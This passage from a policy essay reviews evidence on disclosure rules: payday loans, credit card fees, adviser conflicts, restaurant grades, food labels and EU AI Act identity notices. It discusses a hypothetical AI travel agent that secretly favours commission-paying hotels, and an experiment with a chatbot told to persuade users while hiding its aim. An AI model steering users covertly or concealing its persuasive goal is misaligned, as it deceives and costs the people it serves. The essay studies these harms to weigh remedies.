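It also used the same unit as the stores' prices, so borrowers had nothing to convert. Bertrand and Morse compare adding up the cost to getting a smoker to think about the next year of cigarettes, since the next one alone seems harmless. They cannot say how much of the effect came from this addition and how much from the comparison with a credit card, because the envelope contained both. They also cannot rule out that the three messages worked equally well, so the advantage of dollars over a rate is plausible but unproven.

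Only about a fifth of the customers the cashiers asked agreed to take part, and the lender had no chance to respond by changing its prices. The Credit Slips blog post *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) otherwise praised the work, but described the lender's lack of opportunity to respond as a serious limit on how far the result would apply to a real market.

From January 2012, Texas required payday lenders to give customers a page combining all three messages before every loan. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, compared lending in Texas with lending in other states and found that the page reduced loan volume by 13% for at least the first six months. Lenders did not raise prices to compensate.

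Two Texan cities, Austin and Dallas, went further at the same time. They limited each loan to 20% of the borrower's gross monthly income and made borrowers repay a quarter of the original sum with each renewal. Lenders carried on as before until the cities began enforcing the rules, in May in Austin and in June in Dallas. Loan volume then fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. Once enforced, the limits reduced lending several times as much as the disclosure did, for the same product in the same year.

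However, a fall in borrowing is not necessarily a benefit. The disclosure deterred people who decided against the loan once they saw its full cost, but the cities' limits also stopped people who understood the cost and wanted the money anyway, perhaps to repair the car they drive to work. Bertrand and Morse leave open whether most payday borrowers are making a mistake.

Longer-term data from Texas are less encouraging about disclosure. Texas Appleseed's *Payday and Auto Title Lending in Texas* (2023), an advocacy group's analysis of the state regulator's data, found that the value of new payday and car-title loans fell by 9% between 2012 and 2015 while the fees people paid rose by 34%. A main reason was that instalment lending more than doubled. These figures do not show that disclosure caused the shift, and fees might have risen further without disclosure. But lenders can earn more from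 a different product without raising the price of the old one, and six months of data might not show this.

### Limits on credit card fees

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act) combined limits on fees with a new disclosure. Banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such charges beforehand. Late fees could not exceed $25, or $35 for someone who had already paid late in the previous six months. The disclosure, on the monthly statement, showed how long the debt would last if the customer made only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years.

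*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, used records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks to measure the effects of both. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which are otherwise very similar, so the researchers could compare changes in the two.

Charges for exceeding the limit fell almost to zero, though banks still let many customers do it. Across all customers, the drop in fees was worth 1.6% of the amount they owed, which comes to $11.9 billion a year when applied to the whole country.

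After the disclosure, the share of accounts paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The researchers could not tell whether these customers had previously been paying less or more, so they calculated the most that the disclosure could have saved. They assumed that everyone who switched had been paying nothing. Such customers owed $2,957 on average at an interest rate of 21.7%, and the three-year payment is about 3.7% of the balance. Each would save

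0.037 × $2,957 × 0.217 ≈ $24 a year.

With 0.4% of accounts saving $24, an average balance of $1,251 and a national credit card debt of $744 billion, the total is

0.004 × $24 ÷ $1,251 × $744 billion ≈ $57 million a year.

The limits on fees thus saved customers about 200 times as much as the disclosure could have. The comparison is imperfect because the disclosure addressed slow repayment and the limits addressed fees. Many customers also probably never saw the disclosure, since those who bank online rarely open their statements. But even a disclosure that worked ten times as well would have saved at most $570 million, about a twentieth of what the limits saved.

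Banks and many economists had expected lenders to recover the lost fees by charging more interest. Agarwal and colleagues looked for an increase in interest among customers with low credit scores, who had paid the most in fees, and their best estimate was about zero. Banks may have recovered some of the lost fees this way, but the data make it unlikely that they recovered more than 61%.

They attribute this to imperfect competition among banks and to customers paying little attention to these fees when choosing a card. If customers had compared cards on total cost, banks could have moved the charge from fees to interest without losing business. By the same reasoning, banning commissions that users of an AI agent never see would be more likely to save them money than capping a price they already compare.

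### Effects on richer and poorer people

The fee limits helped people with poor credit the most. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved $57.69 per account each year, compared with $7.59 for everyone else. They did not have to read or decide anything to get these savings.

Disclosure may do the opposite, even when it is short and easy to see. In *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler describe experiments in which more than 3,500 participants chose one of three $100 gift cards as part of their pay. The cards differed in fees and in how soon people could spend the money. Some participants had to click to see the terms, some saw them as a block of text, and others saw the key terms highlighted.

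When one card was clearly the best, highlighting reduced mistakes at all income levels and narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants. When the cheaper card meant waiting for the money, highlighting made better-off participants more likely to wait and avoid the fee. It did not help poorer and financially stressed participants in the same way, and they became more likely than the others to pay for immediate access. Some of their choices amounted to borrowing at more than 200% a year. In follow-up experiments, people still chose immediate access even when the fee took $40 of the $100.

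Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler suggest that the highlighted terms reminded people of their money troubles and drew their attention to immediate needs. Poorer participants did report more stress after seeing the terms, and the most stressed did worse on a later mental task. A simpler explanation for some of the choices is that a person with an overdue bill can have good reason to pay extra to get money quickly. The researchers doubt that this explains fees as high as these.

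The payday studies do not show the same split. Wang and Burke found that the Texas disclosure reduced borrowing in every demographic group they examined, and Bertrand and Morse's dollar envelope had the least effect on people with college degrees. The difference may come from what was disclosed. The envelope gave borrowers another reason to avoid a loan, whereas the highlighted terms drew attention to the fee and how quickly the money would arrive. A prominent notice may therefore help everyone avoid a plainly bad option, yet still widen the gap between rich and poor when the better option requires patience or spare cash.

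### Disclosing what an adviser earns

An AI agent that takes commissions is more like a mortgage broker than a lender. Lenders could pay American brokers for arranging loans at above-market interest rates, and in 2002 the US housing department proposed making brokers disclose these payments. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested such disclosure on about 500 recent mortgage customers. Participants saw the costs of two loans, and some also saw a statement of the broker's payment for one of the loans.

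In one test, the broker's loan was cheaper. Without the statement, about 90% of people recognised this and at most 3% said they would choose the more expensive loan. With it, only 63% to 72% recognised the cheaper loan, depending on the wording, and 16% to 27% chose the more expensive one. In another test, the loans cost the same. Nearly everyone recognised this without the statement, but only about half did with it. Most of those who got it wrong thought the broker's loan cost more.

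People apparently treated the broker's payment as an additional cost, although the prices they were shown already reflected it. The proposed rule would also have applied only to brokers, so a direct lender that made as much from an identical loan would have disclosed nothing and looked cheaper. The researchers left out much of the detail that normally surrounds the disclosure, so fewer people would notice it in real life. The results estimate the effect on those who do read it.

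This is a problem for the one-sentence notice about commissions that seemed promising for a hotel booking. If the partner hotel was the cheapest, the notice could push the user towards a more expensive one. Showing the price of the best alternative beside the notice would reduce that risk. Lacko and Pappalardo likewise concluded that regulators should make loan costs clearer and leave brokers' pay out of disclosures.

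A notice about commissions can also change the advice itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins with an adviser's help. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. Among the 147 participants, advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Estimators earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the estimator saw a note below the advice disclosing this incentive.

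The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Advisers also gave their honest estimates privately, for a separate reward. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more.

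Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments that examined both, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises the results. Support for moral licensing was strong, as people judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came before it. The evidence on strategic exaggeration was more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice for fear that listeners would see through it.

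Listeners corrected too little for the extra bias and earned less with the disclosure than without it. To correct properly, they had to guess how far the conflict had distorted the advice, and the note contained no information about that. People also find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no measurable difference.

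Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which an adviser recommended one of two dice rolls for prizes, and some advisers profited only if the other person chose the much worse roll. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did. People told of the conflict said they trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt or that the person refusing was unwilling to help.

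The same research identified conditions that weaken this pressure. People were less likely to follow the bad advice when they heard about the conflict from an outside source, could choose in private, or had some time to think first. A second opinion from an adviser without a conflict also helped, but only when the bad advice was obviously biased and listeners received both opinions at once and knew which adviser had the conflict.

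Later work has not settled how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, but argue that those favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion depends on clients finding out which advice was bad.

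These advisers were all people, and some of the effects may be weaker with AI agents. Users probably worry less about offending an agent than they do about a doctor or broker, so they may feel less pressure to accept its recommendation. Moral licensing could still affect the managers who decide how strongly the agent favours partners, because a notice lets them tell themselves that users knew. The remedies would require the company to build in a pause or show a recommendation from a source that earns no commission, and it has little commercial reason to do either. A duty of loyalty, which some have proposed for AI agents, would restrict the biased choice itself, much as the CARD Act limited the fees themselves. Like the limits on payday loans in Austin and Dallas, it would probably do little until somebody enforced it.

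## Food labels and restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant hygiene grades avoid most of the faults of contracts and loan papers. A public inspector awards a single letter, which customers see in the window before they go in. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted such grades after research suggested that grading had cut serious food poisoning in Los Angeles by a fifth. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited that finding in 61% of the debates it identified over whether to introduce grades. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who think mandated disclosure chronically fails, once called the Los Angeles scheme an "emblem of simplification".

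### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now they also left a grade card to display in the window. Each restaurant started with 100 points and lost points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

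In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the economists Jin and Leslie used this sudden change to test whether informing customers makes companies improve their products. They matched the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, taken from confidential sales-tax data. Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, so Jin and Leslie could also compare restaurants that had to show their card with restaurants that could choose.

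Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, mostly because the county changed its scoring method. A change in July 1997 added 8.1 points to the average, and another in March 1998 added 2.3. Jin and Leslie estimate that compulsory cards added 4.4 points, or 5.3%. A simple comparison of scores before and after would have made the cards' effect look more than three times as large as this estimate.

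Customers also responded to the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A rather than a B was worth about $13,000 in annual revenue.

Where display was optional, the cards raised scores by 3.9%, nearly as much as compulsory cards did. Those restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule, which most cities adopted within the year. Optional grades had a smaller effect in Maricopa County, Arizona, where violations fell only slightly after the county introduced them in 2011. Jin reported in The Regulatory Review that restaurants there agreed to post a grade online after only 57.6% of inspections, and that 48% of those that declined had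 earned an A. Diners therefore could not infer much about a kitchen's hygiene from a missing grade.

Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. Before the grade cards were introduced, scores were distributed smoothly. Afterwards, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie concluded that some inspectors were ignoring a violation when it would have left a restaurant just short of an A. They therefore checked hospital records for evidence that hygiene had improved.

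### The dispute over food poisoning

In 1998 hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie used a statistical model of these records to estimate that compulsory grades had reduced admissions by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues later estimated that the reduction was 13.1% in the first year and found that it lasted for at least two more years.

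These percentages are based on small numbers. Los Angeles County, with more than nine million people, had between 309 and 431 such admissions a year, so a single outbreak could distort the trend.

Ho and colleagues planned to test restaurant grades in Seattle by counting hospital admissions, but found that admissions fluctuate so much that the trial would probably miss even a 20% fall. To find out why a fall had been detectable in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the infection reports that Californian doctors and laboratories must file. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections were still falling when the first grade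 cards went up.

Orange County, which borders Los Angeles and did not grade its restaurants, had almost the same history:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable fall in illness when the outbreak ended. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, and so credited the grades with the end of the outbreak. Ho and colleagues ran the same model as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" of about the same size, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

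The model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a further comparison, since restaurant hygiene should not affect them. A full comparison of this kind subtracts twice:

effect = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Ho and colleagues took the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere". After 1998, foodborne admissions were about 17% lower in both places. Other digestive admissions were about 8% higher in Los Angeles and 9% higher elsewhere. In percentage points, the effect is roughly

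(−17 + 17) − (8 − 9) = 1,

which is too small to distinguish from zero. Jin and Leslie's model, however, allowed the two types of illness to follow different trends only in Los Angeles. Everywhere else it assumed a common trend, which averaged a fall in one with a rise in the other and came out nearly flat. Next to that flat line, the fall in Los Angeles looked exceptional.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and Northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider this implausible because San Diego is 120 miles away. Inspectors also needed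 months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, admissions fell by similar amounts across the region, beginning in 1994, a pattern that the outbreak explains much better than the grades do.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. The grades pass the tests of notice and decision, because diners noticed them and acted on them, and restaurants with good grades earned more. But without the hospital figures, it is much harder to tell how much restaurants cleaned up their kitchens and how much inspectors became more lenient, and the benefit to diners' health remains unproven.

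Evidence from New York City is more favourable. Food Safety Magazine reports that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year after the city began posting grades in 2010, with no similar trend in the rest of the state. This comparison has the same weakness as the original one in Los Angeles, because a city and the rest of its state can differ in more than restaurant grades.

### Calorie counts, warnings and trans fat

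Calorie labels have been tested more rigorously, because researchers can put them on some menus and leave them off others. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. In the 16 randomised studies that measured what people chose, with 9,850 participants, labels reduced the energy in a 600-kilocalorie meal by 11 kilocalories, or 1.8%, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 kilocalories. That reduction is less than the energy in a teaspoon of sugar.

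The reviewers have high confidence in that figure. They have little confidence in their larger estimate, a 35-kilocalorie reduction in what people ate, because most of the studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories. Most of the 25 studies involved better-off people, so they provide little evidence about how labels affect people on low incomes.

Clarke and colleagues argue that even 11 kilocalories could matter across a whole population. Their review did not cover how food companies respond to labels. If a restaurant puts less oil in a dish, everyone who orders it gets fewer calories, including people who never read the calorie counts on the menu.

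Since June 2016, packaged food in Chile has had to carry a black octagon, shaped like a stop sign, for each limit it exceeds on sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues studied household purchases and reported in 2021 that Chileans bought 24% fewer calories from products that needed a warning than expected from earlier trends. They replaced many of those calories with other products, so the total calories they bought were only 3.5% lower, though total sugar was 10% lower. The study had no similar country without the law for comparison, so its estimates assume that the earlier trends would have continued. The law also restricted advertising to children and banned the sale of labelled food in schools.

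Households may buy less sugar because they shop differently or because manufacturers change their recipes. A family that buys the same cereal every week takes home less sugar if the manufacturer removes some. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found in 2020 that manufacturers had changed their recipes. The share of products that exceeded at least one limit fell from 51% before the law to 44% soon after it took effect.

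In a 2023 study of breakfast cereal, the economists Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero distinguished shoppers' response to the labels from manufacturers'. Shoppers switched from labelled to unlabelled cereals, mainly when they had wrongly thought the labelled product was healthy. Manufacturers reformulated many cereals to fall just below a limit, much as Los Angeles restaurants clustered at a score of 90. The researchers estimated that shoppers gained from the labels overall and that the new recipes increased the gain. These recipes also reached people who ignored the labels.

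Trans fat is the clearest case of labels changing products. Most of it came from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, an industrial ingredient that raises the risk of heart disease. American food labels have had to state the amount since January 2006. Hubert Vesper and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labelling contributed to this fall, but so did restrictions on trans fat in restaurants, which New York City and several other places introduced during those years. In 2019, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of food label and found that labelling led sellers to cut the trans fat in products by about 64% and buyers to consume about 7% fewer calories.

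The cost of changing the product probably explains much of the difference. Manufacturers could replace partially hydrogenated oil with other oils at modest cost and advertise "0 g trans fat", so the informed-minority argument could work because the threat of losing a small share of customers was enough to make them switch. Cutting the calories in a hamburger is harder without changing what the customer wanted to buy.

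Even with labelling, people could still eat trans fat from products whose labels showed none, because manufacturers could round anything under half a gram per serving down to zero. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, withdrew its approval of partially hydrogenated oils and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using them.

### Why some labels work

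Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They found many ineffective or counterproductive, and tried to explain why others worked. In their account, a policy succeeds when people use the information in a decision they already make, and companies notice the effect of those choices and change what they sell.

To work, a disclosure must reach people when they are choosing and fit their existing habits. A diner outside a restaurant is already deciding whether to go in, so reading a letter grade in the window takes almost no extra effort. Hardly anyone would travel to a county office before dinner to read the same inspection result. Diners' choices must also affect the seller's income, as they did in Los Angeles, where the difference between an A and a B was about 5% of revenue.

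An experiment with the review site Yelp supports the emphasis on timing. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp added San Francisco's already public hygiene scores to restaurants' pages, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then designed an alert that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to earn a second one. The inspections did not change, so these effects came from where and how people saw the results.

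Calorie counts are well timed, since they appear on the menu as the customer orders, but they change what people choose by 1.8%, which gives a restaurant little reason to alter its recipes. The case of trans fat suggests that companies may also act before customers do if they expect bad publicity. Similarly, according to Jin, when the US government required rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles, carmakers had to quantify the risk, and they went on to improve the measurements and adopt industry standards to reduce the risk.

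Ho and colleagues point out that *Full Disclosure* treats restaurant grading as the model of a successful disclosure and relies entirely on the Los Angeles evidence for it. Losing the health finding weakens the book's claim that grading achieved its purpose. It affects the explanation of how people and companies respond less, because that explanation rests on the findings about revenue and scores. The conditions are still lessons drawn from past cases, and meeting all of them would not guarantee that a new label worked.

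### Inaccurate labels and added sesame

A label can help people only if it is accurate, and the American nutrition label, which advocates often take as a model for disclosures about AI training data, has a poor record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The finding covers only those two vitamins, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of calorie or fat figures. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, both later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

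Nutrition labels rely on companies' own declarations, and federal law gives shoppers no right to sue over a false label. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, but they have little reason to challenge an error that doesn't reduce their sales. Shen and colleagues describe the result as delegation to private companies. Apple's privacy labels also rely on companies' declarations, but restaurants don't assign their own hygiene grades.

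Public inspectors make mistakes too. The Transparency Policy Project summarises earlier research by Ho that found inflated grades in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Jin responds that regulators should improve the measurements before they abandon the policy. She notes that Congress required the rollover ratings to become more accurate over time.

An accurate label can also leave people worse off. In January 2023, sesame became the ninth allergen that American manufacturers must declare. Many bakeries made bread with and without sesame on the same equipment, and keeping every trace out of the plain loaves was difficult and expensive. Some found it easier to add a little sesame flour to those loaves and list it as an ingredient. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that the restaurant chain Olive Garden was doing this with its breadsticks. As a result,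 people with a sesame allergy had more reliable labels but fewer foods they could eat.

The manufacturers had complied with the law, and the FDA could not treat the added flour as a labelling violation. The rule had made it cheaper to add sesame and declare it than to keep sesame out of the product. A rule on commissions could have the same effect on AI agents. If a travel company had to work out which of its agent's recommendations a commission had influenced, and risked a penalty for missing one, it might attach the notice to every hotel. It would then have less reason to keep any hotel free of commissions, and Ruth could no longer use the notice to tell the hotels apart.

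### Could an AI agent have a grade?

A grade for an agent like Ruth's could be based on overpayment. A tester could send the agent several hundred hotel requests, search the same booking sites independently, and compare each hotel the agent chose with the cheapest one that met the request and was rated at least as highly. Ruth overpaid by 18%, and the average over all the requests would show whether that was typical. The tester would not need to see the system prompt or the list of subagents.

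Other qualities would be harder to grade. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie cautioned that restaurant grades would not transfer easily to health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care at any price. He also warned that insurers might change their behaviour to earn a good grade even where the criteria did not suit them. Travellers' priorities differ too, and an agent graded only on price might start booking the noisy rooms that Ruth dislikes. A single letter would suit narrow questions with a clear right answer, such as whether the agent stays within a spending limit. Users would learn little from it about a general-purpose agent that books hotels well but handles email badly.

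The grade would also need an inspector. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random. Agents would need far more frequent tests, which software could run, because a company can change an agent's instructions or model overnight. The test requests would have to look like those of ordinary customers, or the company could give the tester better service. If the company tested its own agent instead, the results would be about as trustworthy as the vitamin figures of 1994.

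Ruth chooses twice, first the agent when she installs the app and then a hotel when she presses the confirm button. A grade for the whole agent belongs in the app store, the closest equivalent to a restaurant window. But she may see it there only once, years before a particular booking, or never if the agent came with her phone. At the confirm button, the price of the best alternative would be more useful to her than a letter grade. If the agent booked without asking her to confirm, she would have to get any information before she delegated the task.

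Finally, Ruth needs an alternative if she is to act on a grade. Diners in Los Angeles could choose among some 20,000 restaurants, and a restaurant with an A was often a short walk from one with a C. Ruth might have only a handful of AI travel agents to choose from, and switching would mean losing the notes her current agent has stored on her preferences. If all of them got a C, her only alternative would be to book the hotel herself.

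Suppose nonetheless that the market offered good alternatives and that users reacted to grades as strongly as diners did. The travel company would then lose about 5% of its revenue by having a B instead of an A, so it would gain from dropping its preference for partner hotels if doing so cost less than that. The grade would give it a far stronger incentive than a long document that hardly anyone opens. But if the preference brought in a tenth of its revenue, the company would still do better to keep it and display the B.

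## Telling users that they are talking to an AI and what it is trying to do

Any company can put a one-sentence notice on a screen without needing an inspector, as a hygiene grade does. Lawmakers have mostly asked for identity labels, which tell people they are dealing with an AI system. A purpose disclosure goes further by telling them what a company has instructed the system to achieve. In the most direct comparison so far, an identity label had no measurable effect on a chatbot's influence, but adding a purpose disclosure halved it.

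### What Article 50(1) requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their AI systems so that people who interact directly with them learn that they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers everyone the system interacts with, not only the provider's customers. A provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

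The law does not prescribe the form of the notice. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission says that people must get the notice no later than their first interaction and must be able to see it without searching. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where the risks are greater, for example in financial advice, with AI companions, or where users need to keep control of an agent's actions. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

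A provider can skip the notice if a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law. The Commission limits the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on a company's help page does not. The fact that most people know chatbots exist is not enough, and the exception does not apply if children, elderly people or others who might be confused can use the system. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent.

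Agents fall under Article 50(1) if they can interact with people, whether the user or someone else they contact during a task. Suppose Ruth's agent emails a hotel to ask whether a room faces the street. On the Commission's reading, the receptionist must be told that an AI wrote the email and is acting for Ruth. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, in which case they must build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Exchanges between machines are exempt if no person is meant to see the output, so the rule probably does not apply when the agent fills in a hotel's online booking form. Ruth should get a notice at the start of each new interaction and at key steps, such as when the agent asks her to authorise a payment.

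The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes beyond Article 50(1), which mentions only that the system is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Even if the court agrees with the Commission, Ruth would not learn about the partner hotels from this disclosure, because her agent could truthfully say that it acts for her while following the company's instruction to favour hotels that pay a commission. Article 50(1) does not cover that instruction, though the ban on misleading omissions in EU consumer law might.

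### An experiment with 1,500 British adults

Days before Article 50(1) took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of notice on 1,500 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, without telling them that this was its goal, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They chose the 60 policies mainly because chatbots had been good at changing people's minds about them in an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues.

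Participants saw one of three versions, which differed only in the notice:

| Notice | Participants | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity label: a card before the chat and a banner during it, stating that the other party was an AI chatbot | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and purpose disclosure: the same card and banner, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its instruction to hide its aim, and part of its system prompt word for word | 497 | 6.3 points |

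People had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds. The chatbot's software received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

### Why the identity label made no difference

A small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there isn't one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided that an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then tested separately whether the data ruled out a reduction and an increase of at least that size. At the usual 5% standard, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7.

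The raw difference between the two groups was half a point. But the group with the label started out slightly less favourable to the policies, which left a little more room for support to rise. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The confidence interval is

0.06 ± 1.645 × 1.23 ≈ −2.0 to 2.1,

which is well inside the limits. The limits themselves were generous, since a label that reduced persuasion by 3.6 points would have removed more than a quarter of it and still counted as making no difference. The interval is more informative. It suggests that the label reduced persuasion by at most about two points, or a sixth.

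Participants had not overlooked the label, as 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. They just did not learn anything from it. In the group without a notice, 98% also said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% "remembered" a label that had never been there. Only about 2% of people, then, could have learned something from the label. Even if it had made all of them immune to the chatbot, it would have reduced average persuasion by only

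0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25 points,

far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company offering this chatbot to the general public would have to label it, even though 98% of people recognised the AI unprompted and it might seem too obvious to need a label. That requirement is defensible, because people who take part in online surveys probably know chatbots better than most, and a label is easy to add. But the label in the experiment did little to help people adjust their trust, which is the Commission's aim. It had no meaningful effect on how warmly they felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

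### What the purpose disclosure changed

Adding the purpose disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they silently argued against it more. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but were not measurably angrier. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which might discourage some organisations from using such chatbots.

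The experiment involved one model, one style of persuasion and a single conversation. People who saw the same warning every day might stop noticing it. Participants also had to wait before dismissing the card and then chat for at least two rounds, while a real user could dismiss it at once or refuse to talk. Even so, only 79% of the people who saw the purpose disclosure remembered it. Outside an experiment, a company could mislead users about its chatbot's purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

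Less persuasion is not necessarily a benefit either, because disclosing an AI's purpose can weaken true arguments as well as false ones. The main result measures how far opinions moved, not whether they became better informed. Still, there was some reason for caution, since in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of one model's factual claims were accurate when it was instructed to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

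The purpose disclosure also combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. People may have reacted to the warning that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion, to learning that it had been told to hide this, or to seeing its real instructions. The result is therefore not evidence that publishing whole system prompts would have the same effect.

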